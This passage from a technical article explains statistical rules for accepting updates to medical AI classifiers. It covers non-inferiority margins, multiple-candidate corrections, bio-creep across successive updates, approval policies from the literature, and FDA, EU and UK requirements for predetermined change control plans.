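Sensitivity can fall sharply even when overall accuracy barely changes. Suppose 100,000 people are tested, 1,000 of them have the condition, and the two versions disagree on only 100 people, or 0.1%. If all 100 have the condition and only the incumbent detects them, the candidate's sensitivity is 10 percentage points lower. Balachandran's first step would pass this candidate without using any labels. It would even pass a program that classified everyone as healthy if the incumbent had 88% sensitivity and no false alarms, because the two would disagree on only 0.88% of people.

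Balachandran's method can give separate guarantees for groups such as regions or types of document, but the developers must be able to tell which group a case belongs to before labelling it, which they can't do for people with the condition. The method can also give missed cases more weight than false alarms, which amounts to testing net benefit. At 1% prevalence, however, a loss of 5 percentage points in sensitivity means only 0.0005 fewer true positives per person tested. The tolerance would therefore have to be one-twentieth of the 1% used in Balachandran's experiments, which would require more labels.

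Labelling every disagreement is safer and can still save a lot of work. With 1% prevalence and the discordance rates used above, the sensitivity test needs about 42,100 scans to include 421 people with the condition. The versions would disagree on about 42 of those people and 3,330 of the others, so experts would label roughly 3,400 scans instead of 42,100. These labels give the number of cases gained and lost, which is enough if the plan limits extra missed cases per 10,000 people tested.

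If the margin is in points of sensitivity, the maker also has to estimate how many people in the test set have the condition. Labelling a random sample of the agreements would help, but a sample of 2,000 scans would contain only about 20 cases, and an estimate based on so few could easily be wrong by 40%.

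## Several candidate versions and successive updates

The sample sizes above are for testing one candidate once. But retraining takes little effort, so a maker may have dozens of versions to choose from and may want to release a new one every few months. Both practices give unacceptable versions more chances to pass.

### Many candidates, one test set

Zhang and colleagues simulated a maker who tests up to 100 candidates and may release any that passes. Every candidate had truly lost 2.05 points, slightly more than the 2-point margin, so every release was a mistake. Each test had a 5% error rate and used 2,048 examples. With 100 candidates, the maker released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials, even though each had about a 3.6% chance of passing on its own. When the maker divided the error rate by the number of candidates, harmful releases fell to 3.0% of trials.

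The 97.5% is close to a worst case. The simulated candidates passed or failed independently, but versions of one model make many of the same mistakes on the same scans, so they tend to pass or fail together. A loss of 2.05 points is also only slightly more than the permitted 2. But candidates with larger losses can pass when the test set is smaller. Suppose the test uses 421 people with the condition, a 5-point margin and a 2.5% error rate, and each candidate disagrees with the incumbent on 10% of these people. A candidate that has lost 6 points of sensitivity passes about 0.4% of the time. If 100 such candidates had independent results, at least one would pass about a third of the time.

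### Splitting the error rate or fixing the order

The simplest correction is again Bonferroni's, which here splits the error rate among the candidates. With ten candidates and a total of 2.5%, each test uses 0.25%. The chance that at least one unacceptable candidate passes is at most the sum of the unacceptable candidates' individual chances of passing, so it stays within 2.5%. The shares can be unequal, so a maker with a clear favourite can give it most of the error rate. Testing non-inferiority on several endpoints still needs no separate correction.

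When the significance level is split among candidates, the required sample size grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. In the same example, a single candidate that performs the same as the incumbent has a 90% chance of passing with 421 people with the condition. Keeping that chance at 90% takes about 670 such people with ten candidates and about 910 with 100.

A maker that fixes the order of the tests beforehand can test each candidate at the full 2.5% level. It stops at the first failure and may release any candidate that has already passed. It can release an unacceptable candidate only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes its test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If the order is poorly chosen, a good candidate may go untested because an earlier one failed.

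Zhang and colleagues prefer to choose a version on separate development data, where the maker can compare as many versions as it likes, and then test only the chosen version on new cases. They simulated this with 441 blends of an old and a new model. With 2,048 examples per slice for choosing the blend and another 2,048 per slice for the test, no harmful blend passed in 4,000 trials. In 2.5% of trials, the chosen blend failed the test and the old model stayed in use.

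A maker who adjusts a failed candidate and retests it on the same patients is conducting another search, and the test data have now influenced the design. Zhang and colleagues require a second attempt to use new data or follow a valid plan for repeated testing that the maker fixed beforehand.

### BRIDGE: choosing and judging with the same labels

Separate test data are expensive when labels are scarce. BRIDGE, the acceptance rule that Sunaryono proposed in October 2026, uses the same labelled cases to choose an update and to judge it, but never judges a version on the cases that selected it. This is called cross-fitting. In the standard version, the steps are:

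1. Divide 1,800 labelled cases into three parts of 600.
2. Choose the best of 173 candidates on two parts and compare it with the current model on the third. Do this three times, holding back a different part each time.
3. Pool the three comparisons and resample them 20,000 times. Accept the update if the gain exceeds half a point in at least 95% of the resamples.
4. Choose again among the 173 candidates, now with all 1,800 cases, and release the winner.

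The candidates use different decision thresholds or average the current model's scores with those of other models. The next table shows the share of accepted updates that were no better than the current model on separate data (false improvements) and the effect of each component of BRIDGE.

| Rule | 11 new datasets | 12 clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any measured gain | 19.1% | 20.0% |
| Cross-fitting only | 10.8% | 7.7% |
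| Minimum gain only | 10.2% | 2.7% |
| Lower bound from resampling only | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Lower bound and minimum gain | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three (BRIDGE) | 1.1% | 0% |

Cross-fitting adds little here once a rule has the other two components, but it matters more when there are many candidates. On 11 further datasets with 11,249 candidates, the false-improvement rate was 9.2% without cross-fitting and 3.4% with it.

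BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions on the new datasets, the simple rule accepted 59.5 updates that truly gained more than half a point, and BRIDGE accepted 24.9. On the clinical tasks, the figures were 62.4 and 49.9. A rule that set aside some of the labels only for testing had a similar false-improvement rate but accepted fewer of these updates than BRIDGE.

The clinical result, a fall from 20.0% to 0%, is less certain than it looks. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all the false improvements under the simple rule came from two American health surveys. When Sunaryono treated the sources as the unit of analysis, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The clinical run was also a repeat of an earlier run, which used a different metric and failed its preset criterion.

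A bigger limitation for medical classifiers is that BRIDGE tests only one metric at a time. The main clinical analysis used net benefit, and the 197 extra false positives per 1,000 patients reduced specificity by at least 19.7 points on average, about four times what a 5-point non-inferiority margin would allow. Much of this drop probably came from lowering the threshold, since the original models flagged patients only above 50% risk, while net benefit was calculated as if doctors would act at 20%.

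The lower bound in BRIDGE is not a true confidence bound either, because the resampling doesn't repeat the choice of candidate and the released version can differ from those judged. The 1.1% describes how the rule performed over many updates and is not a guarantee for any particular one. A maker could use BRIDGE to find a promising update, then test its sensitivity and specificity on new patients.

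### How acceptable changes add up

A series of updates could make a classifier much worse even if the maker tested one candidate at a time and every test result were correct. Suppose the rule is "non-inferior with a gain" and both margins are 0.05. Each update lowers one endpoint by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the endpoint that falls alternates. Every update is acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two consecutive updates lower both endpoints by a net 0.0125.

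| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.00% | 90.00% | |
| 1 | 85.50% | 91.25% | acceptable |
| 2 | 86.75% | 88.75% | worse on both endpoints |
| 7 | 81.75% | 87.50% | sensitivity has lost more than the margin |
| 8 | 83.00% | 85.00% | 5 points worse on both |
| 20 | 75.50% | 77.50% | 12.5 points worse on both |

This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug research, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was tested against. Bio-creep is faster under the "non-inferior everywhere" rule because a single update can lose almost 5 points on both endpoints. Feng and colleagues consider the risk greater for software than for drugs because developers can change software quickly and can see earlier results when they design the next version.

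Statistical errors also accumulate. If a maker submits 20 unacceptable candidates over several years and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng and colleagues study approval policies that a regulator could authorise once and a manufacturer could then apply without further review. The manufacturer proposes a new model at regular intervals, and the policy determines whether to approve it. Because the model may have been trained on all earlier data, the policy tests it only on patients whose data arrive after the proposal.

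The simplest policy is to compare every candidate with the first version. This keeps performance from falling far below the original but doesn't protect later improvements. If sensitivity has risen from 70% to 80%, a candidate with 71% can still replace the better model. Comparing with the latest version protects recent gains but allows bio-creep.

Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. The candidate must be acceptable relative to all of them, so its sensitivity and specificity can't fall more than the margin below the highest values any approved version has reached. It must also beat each approved version on at least one endpoint. In the example above, this policy would reject the second update, which is worse than the original on both endpoints. The policy would also prevent a maker from collecting approvals by alternating between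 two models.

Paired testing makes it practical to compare a candidate with every old version, because they can all be run on the same new scans. A drug trial would need another group of patients for each old drug.

### Counting bad approvals

Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. Their first policy limits the bad-approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In their simulations the limit is 0.2 over 15 periods, or roughly one bad approval every 75 periods. With one proposal a month, that would be about one every six years.

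The policy uses gatekeeping, which means it tests each candidate against the approved versions from oldest to latest and stops at the first failure. As with the fixed order for several candidates, each test can use the candidate's full error rate. If the models have been improving, the oldest version is the easiest to beat, so starting with it gives a good candidate the best chance.

Gatekeeping also deals with overlapping tests. A candidate may wait several periods while data accumulate. Each period, the policy checks the results with a group sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the data without raising the total error rate. If candidates 1 and 2 are both under test against the original and candidate 1 is approved first, candidate 2 must then also be compared with candidate 1. The plan includes that comparison from the start, so candidate 2 can continue without a new test.

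The limit of 0.2 is an error budget. Each new candidate uses part of it, and the policy recovers that part when the candidate's tests drop out of the window. If 15 candidates share the budget equally, each gets about 0.013. A longer window gives stronger protection but leaves less for each candidate. With an infinite window, the policy never recovers anything, so later candidates have very little chance of passing.

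A second policy allows more bad approvals when the maker produces more new benchmarks. An approved version becomes a benchmark if it also passes a superiority test against the previous benchmark. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. With a limit of 0.2, a maker who produces four new benchmarks within the window may have one bad approval on average. The policy limits wrongly named benchmarks in the same way. It suits a maker who wants the model to improve over time and can tolerate an occasional setback.

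### What the simulations showed

Feng and colleagues compared these policies in simulations, running each scenario 50 times. The endpoints were sensitivity and specificity, each with a 5-point margin. The policies that compared candidates only with the first or the latest version used a 5% error rate for every test.

In the "decline" scenario, the maker proposed updates like those in the table above, each losing 2.5 points on one endpoint and gaining 1.25 on the other. In "ups and downs", the proposed models improved for 15 periods and then alternately worsened and improved for 10 periods at a time. In "more data", the maker retrained one model on a growing dataset. In "large gains", each proposal was 4 points better than the version in use on both endpoints. The table gives sensitivity at the end of the first two scenarios and average sensitivity over the whole of the last two.

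| Policy | Decline, final | Ups and downs, final | More data, average | Large gains, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Compare with every version, limit bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
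| Compare with every version, reward benchmarks | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

In the decline scenario, the policy that compared each update only with the latest version approved about nine updates and ended with a sensitivity of 0.715 and a specificity of 0.719. Both were about 7 percentage points below the original version's values, a drop larger than the margin. The two policies with error control approved about one update each and ended near 0.78 on both endpoints.

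Comparing each candidate with the first version worked just as well in the decline scenario but failed in the one with ups and downs. There it approved about 42 updates and ended 5 points below the policies with error control, because it kept replacing good models with worse ones that still outperformed the original. The latest-version policy did slightly better than error control in that scenario. So each simple policy failed in one of the two scenarios, and a maker can't know beforehand which kind of candidates it will produce.

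These simulated makers were unusually bad at choosing updates. A real maker is unlikely to keep submitting models that did worse on its own development data, so the first two scenarios show what a policy would permit rather than what is likely to happen.

### The cost of waiting

Error control delays good updates. In the "large gains" scenario, average sensitivity was 0.753 when the policy limited bad approvals and 0.771 when it compared updates only with the latest version. Rewarding benchmarks slightly narrowed the gap.

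When the data grew over time, requiring any test at all caused most of the delay. Average sensitivity was 0.922 without required testing, 0.840 when the maker had to test each update against the latest version, and 0.825 under the stricter policy. By the end, all the policies that allowed updates had a sensitivity of at least 0.95. A strict policy may reject several small improvements, but the maker eventually proposes a model so much better than the approved one that it passes easily.

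Feng and colleagues' figures for the "large gains" scenario are inconsistent. In the text of their 2019 preprint, they report that the final models under the benchmark policy and the latest-version policy differed by 4% on average, but in the table they list 0.802 on both endpoints for both policies. They repeat the 4% in the 2021 journal version. A gap of 4 points would mean that the benchmark policy ended one update behind.

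The table suggests that the slower policy caught up. Even the policy that approved all 18 proposals ended at 0.803, so the simulated models seem to have reached a ceiling after about three updates. The scenario was meant to prevent slow policies from catching up, but the ceiling allowed them to. If models kept improving by 4 points at a time, a slower policy could still be behind at the end, and the loss from error control would be larger than these averages show.

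### When patients or rankings change

The guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay much the same, though it is often enough for the versions to keep their ranking. In one simulation, the performance of all models rose and fell together, and every candidate was always unacceptable. The policy that limited bad approvals made only 0.02 of them in its worst window, far below the limit of 0.2. Sensitivity still ended at 0.651, compared with an average of 0.712 over the run, because blocking bad updates can't stop the current model from getting worse as patients change. Keeping the first version gave almost the same result.

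The policy fails when the ranking of the versions changes over time. Feng and colleagues simulated candidates that were worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times, because their performance rose when the approved version's fell. The policy approved some of them based on good periods that then ended. Final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the first version. The gap partly reflects when in the cycle the simulation stopped, since average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.687 with updates and 0.712 without.

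It is hard to say which approvals are bad in this situation, because a candidate that looks worse next month may look better the month after. Feng and colleagues advise makers to check that rankings are stable before relying on the policy, for instance by tracking a moving average of each earlier proposal's performance. This requires running both rejected and approved versions on new patients.

Balachandran reports a similar problem with the method that labels only disagreements. The method's confidence intervals should miss the true difference at most 5% of the time. They missed the running average of the true difference 6.3% of the time when the data changed smoothly during a test, and 15.6% of the time when the data changed in sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation on a sliding window of recent cases reduced these rates to 0.01% and 6.5%. A window makes the result more current but leaves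 fewer cases for each decision.

### An unlimited series of updates

A maker can, in principle, limit the overall error rate across the whole life of a device. Balachandran gives each successive update a smaller share of a fixed total, in proportion to 1/*k*² for update number *k*, so the shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates follow. With a total of 2.5%, the first update gets about 1.5%, the tenth 0.015% and the hundredth 0.00015%. In the example with a 5-point margin and a 10% discordance rate, the required number of people with the condition rises to about 475, 960 and 1,400 for these three updates.

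Feng and colleagues are less optimistic and conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without approving good updates much more slowly. The conclusions differ mainly because of the data available. Feng and colleagues' candidates must pass within a limited time and with a limited number of patients, so a smaller error rate leads to more rejections. A maker who can collect two or three times as many cases avoids many of these rejections.

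Balachandran says that the shrinking shares rule out bio-creep "in the family-wise sense", but this covers only wrong verdicts. If each update may lose up to 1 point, ten updates that each lose 0.9 points reduce performance by 9 points without any wrong verdicts. Zhang and colleagues make the same point and suggest either comparing every release with a fixed reference or setting a budget for the total loss. Spreading a budget of 5 points over ten updates, for example, leaves a margin of half a point for each, which would require about 42,000 people with the condition instead of 421. Comparing with a fixed reference keeps the 5-point margin.

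Each update also needs fresh test data. Balachandran says successive tests may share data because their error rates still add up to the same total, but this is safe only if the later candidates don't depend on the shared data. If the maker trained on those cases, or used earlier results from them to design the next version, each test can be wrong more often than its stated error rate, and the total error rate is no longer limited.

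Feng and colleagues suggest that experts examine the device thoroughly every couple of years, and that the maker use an automatic approval policy to release updates in between. The experts could look for changes in the patient population and in the ranking of versions, which the error budget does not cover.

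## What regulators ask for in an update plan

In the United States, the closest equivalent to Feng and colleagues' approval policies is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release the listed updates without another submission if they pass the tests in the plan. The maker proposes nearly all the statistical details of those tests, including the margins.

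### From the 2019 discussion paper to the 2025 guidance

FDA introduced the idea of an update plan in its April 2019 discussion paper. The agency accepted some plans before any law mentioned them, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Congress gave FDA explicit authority in December 2022, including the power to set performance requirements for changes made under a plan. FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and final versions in December 2024 and August 2025. Both final versions describe the same three-part plan.

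The 2025 version still seems to be current. In September 2026, the insurer Medmarc treated it as FDA's final guidance (*IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*), and *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) cites it with an access date of 6 October. More guidance may follow. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and AI is among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

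The guidance is not binding, and makers don't have to use a plan. In FDA's webinar transcript *Final Guidance* (2025), officials confirm that a maker can still submit each significant change separately. But once FDA has authorised a plan, a maker who uses it has to follow it exactly. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The update then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists the retraining.

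### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change and the performance it should achieve. FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the maker can test, all within the device's existing intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

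Versions tailored to individual hospitals are hard to test because each one is a separate candidate, and few hospitals could supply enough people with the condition (421 in the earlier example with a 5-point margin).

The second part, the modification protocol, covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. It contains the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. FDA also expects the maker to monitor the device after an update and asks whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version.

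In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change. For each change, it compares a version containing only that change with the unmodified device. It then considers the changes together, because two changes that each lower sensitivity by 3 points could both meet a 5-point margin but together might lower it by 6.

### What FDA asks about the tests

The table shows what FDA asks for in its December 2024 text and what it leaves the maker to decide. FDA phrases most of its requests as questions for the maker to consider.

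| Subject | What FDA asks for | What the maker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | A study design, performance measures, tests and acceptance criteria for each change | The type of test, error rate, power and margins |
| Comparison | Tests against both the original device and the last modified version | Whether to include the versions in between |
| Several endpoints | A way to test that a gain in one area, such as sensitivity, does not bring an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity | How large a loss is unacceptable, and which endpoints must improve |
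| Subgroups | A list of the high-risk groups to evaluate | Whether each group must pass its own test |
| Reused test data | Safeguards against developers learning too much about the test set | Which safeguards to use, and how often to reuse the data |
| Failed criteria | A commitment to record the failure and not release the change | How to decide whether a failure justifies a second test |

The FDA asks the maker which clinical considerations led to its acceptance criteria, and reviewers can reject a margin they consider too wide.

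Comparing each update with both the original and the last version prevents a long decline below the original, but it doesn't fully protect improvements. Suppose updates have raised sensitivity from 80% to 90%, and three later updates lower it to 86%, 82% and 78%. Each is within 5 points of the version before it, and none is more than 5 points below the original. Feng and colleagues' rule of comparing with every approved version would have stopped the decline at 86%. A maker could adopt that rule under FDA's guidance.

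When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with an existing product that has an update plan, the law requires the comparison to use the version that FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become a comparator only after FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

Reusing test data is riskier when developers see detailed results. A maker could keep the data with an independent group that reports only whether each candidate passed, but developers would still learn something about the data after many attempts. Using an AI system to judge candidates creates a similar problem, because developers may select the version that best suits the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) therefore proposes a separate clinical evaluation of any update that an AI judge helped to select.

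Under an exception to FDA's rule on failures, the maker may repeat the performance test if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, say, a file transfer corrupted the images. But makers are much more likely to investigate failures than successes. If a maker could always find a reason to repeat a failed test on new patients, a candidate's chance of wrongly passing would rise from 2.5% to 4.9%. The plan should therefore list the acceptable reasons for a second test, and someone who doesn't know the results should decide whether one applies.

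### The patient-monitoring example

FDA's patient-monitoring example comes closest to giving a complete acceptance rule for two endpoints. The software analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care units and similar settings, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

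The plan follows the named-gain rule by requiring a significant fall in false alarms as the gain and setting a non-inferiority margin for sensitivity. FDA uses the placeholders *y*% for the baseline sensitivity and *z*% for the margin, but says a real plan should give specific values whenever possible.

In the first scenario, false alarms fall significantly and the sensitivity estimate is "statistically within" the margin, so the maker can release the update. A real plan would need to define that phrase. Suppose the test includes 300 patients who become unstable. The new version detects six that the original misses, and the original detects 12 that the new version misses. The estimated loss of sensitivity is 2 percentage points, which is inside a 3-point margin. But the lower confidence bound is a loss of about 4.8 points, so the update fails a non-inferiority test.

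The plan must also specify how to measure the baseline. Running both versions on the same recordings prevents differences between patient groups from distorting the comparison. For example, suppose the original device had 90% sensitivity in its first study and the new version has 89% in a later one. If the later patients are easier to classify, the original might reach 94% sensitivity on them, and the true loss would be 5 points instead of 1.

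"False-alarm rate" also needs a definition. Suppose the original raises 100 alarms a day, 10 of them real, and the new version raises 55, including the same 10. The number of false alarms halves, from 90 to 45, but the share of alarms that are false falls only from 90% to 82%. A few patients may also cause many of the alarms, so the analysis should not treat every alarm as independent.

In the second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but can also predict instability in advance. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no methods for testing it. The update also does not meet the plan's criterion, because false alarms did not fall.

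### What is known about authorised plans

Only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices that FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 had a predetermined change control plan (Carvalho, 2025, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*). A later study in *JAMA Health Forum* also found that most makers of AI devices were not using these plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Neither source gives the number of plans that disclose their margins.

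FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance requirements for release. It allows makers to leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a summary may omit the details needed to judge a test.

Carvalho describes the public summaries for two devices. Clarius OB AI measures fetuses in ultrasound images to estimate their age and weight. Its plan covers changes to the model, its training and the processing of its output, as well as support for updated scanners. For the first three, the company will compare the original and modified models on technical and clinical measures. SleepStageML identifies stages of sleep from recordings of brain activity, and its plan has acceptance criteria for each change. Carvalho gives no margins, error rates or numerical criteria for passing for either device.

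Under its update plan, the maker of SleepStageML may change the thresholds that determine whether a recording is good enough to analyse. Suppose the software classifies 900 of 1,000 segments of sleep correctly, and a stricter check then rejects 100 of them, half of which it had classified wrongly. Accuracy on the remaining segments rises from 90% to 94.4%, although the model hasn't improved. FDA asks makers how they will handle missing data and whether the main analysis will include every patient. A rule that counted rejected segments would prevent this false improvement.

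Fibresolve helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its maker has updated it under a plan, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the requirements for the update. The new version had to meet the same statistical endpoints for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device. The maker also had to check that the new version's performance in subgroups was non-inferior to the previous version's.

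If the overall endpoints are fixed targets, an update could meet them while performing worse than the version in use. The subgroup tests limit this loss if the groups cover all patients, because overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the groups' sensitivities. Over many updates, small losses in the subgroups could still add up until overall performance fell to the fixed targets.

### Co-primary endpoints in drug trials

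In its 2022 guidance on multiple endpoints, FDA calls endpoints co-primary if a drug must show an effect on every one. A migraine drug, for example, may have to increase both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Makers of a combination vaccine typically have to show that it works against each disease it covers. FDA requires no correction for multiple testing in such trials, but advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints, because each additional one reduces power.

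FDA's centres for drugs and biological products wrote this guidance for their own products, so it is not a policy on devices. The statistical reasoning also applies to classifiers. The advice to be wary of more than two endpoints is harder to apply, because sensitivity and specificity in two subgroups make four endpoints. Stored scans can make it cheaper to enlarge the study and restore the lost power.

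FDA treats a trial differently if success on any one endpoint is enough. For example, a trial of a burn treatment needs a correction for multiple testing if either faster healing or less scarring would count as success. "Non-inferior with a gain" combines this situation with the one in which every endpoint must succeed.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the product meets legal requirements) after a "substantial modification". Changes that the maker defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this documentation must be.

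Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which an update may count as a significant change and need a new assessment. A proposed reform would add PCCPs to that regulation, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. Until then, an update could be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act but still need one under the device rules.

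The UK device regulator (MHRA), FDA and Health Canada jointly published five guiding principles for these plans in *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which sets out principles that regulators can use for their own rules. It covers all medical software, including software without AI.

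### What to fix before seeing the test data

Whatever the country, the maker should settle these points in writing before anyone sees how the candidate performs on the test data:

1. The purpose of the change, and the endpoint that should improve if the maker can name one.
2. The exact candidate and its decision threshold, or the procedure for choosing them on separate data.
3. The earlier versions that the candidate will face.
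4. The patients, hospitals and equipment in the test, including the mix of easy and hard cases.
5. The method for deciding who has the condition, and what to do with unclear cases.
6. The definition of each endpoint, including how to score cases that the software cannot process.
7. The subgroups that must pass their own tests, and those for which the maker will only report results.
8. The acceptance rule, with a margin for each endpoint, any minimum gain and the clinical reasons for them.
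9. The prevalence and the relative harm of each error, if the rule uses net benefit.
10. The statistical tests, the error rate, and how to share it among endpoints, candidates and successive updates.
11. The number of people with and without the condition, the assumptions behind those numbers, and the timing of any early look at the results.
12. Who can see the test data and results, and whether later candidates may use the same data.
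13. The consequences of a failure, including the only reasons that would justify a second test.
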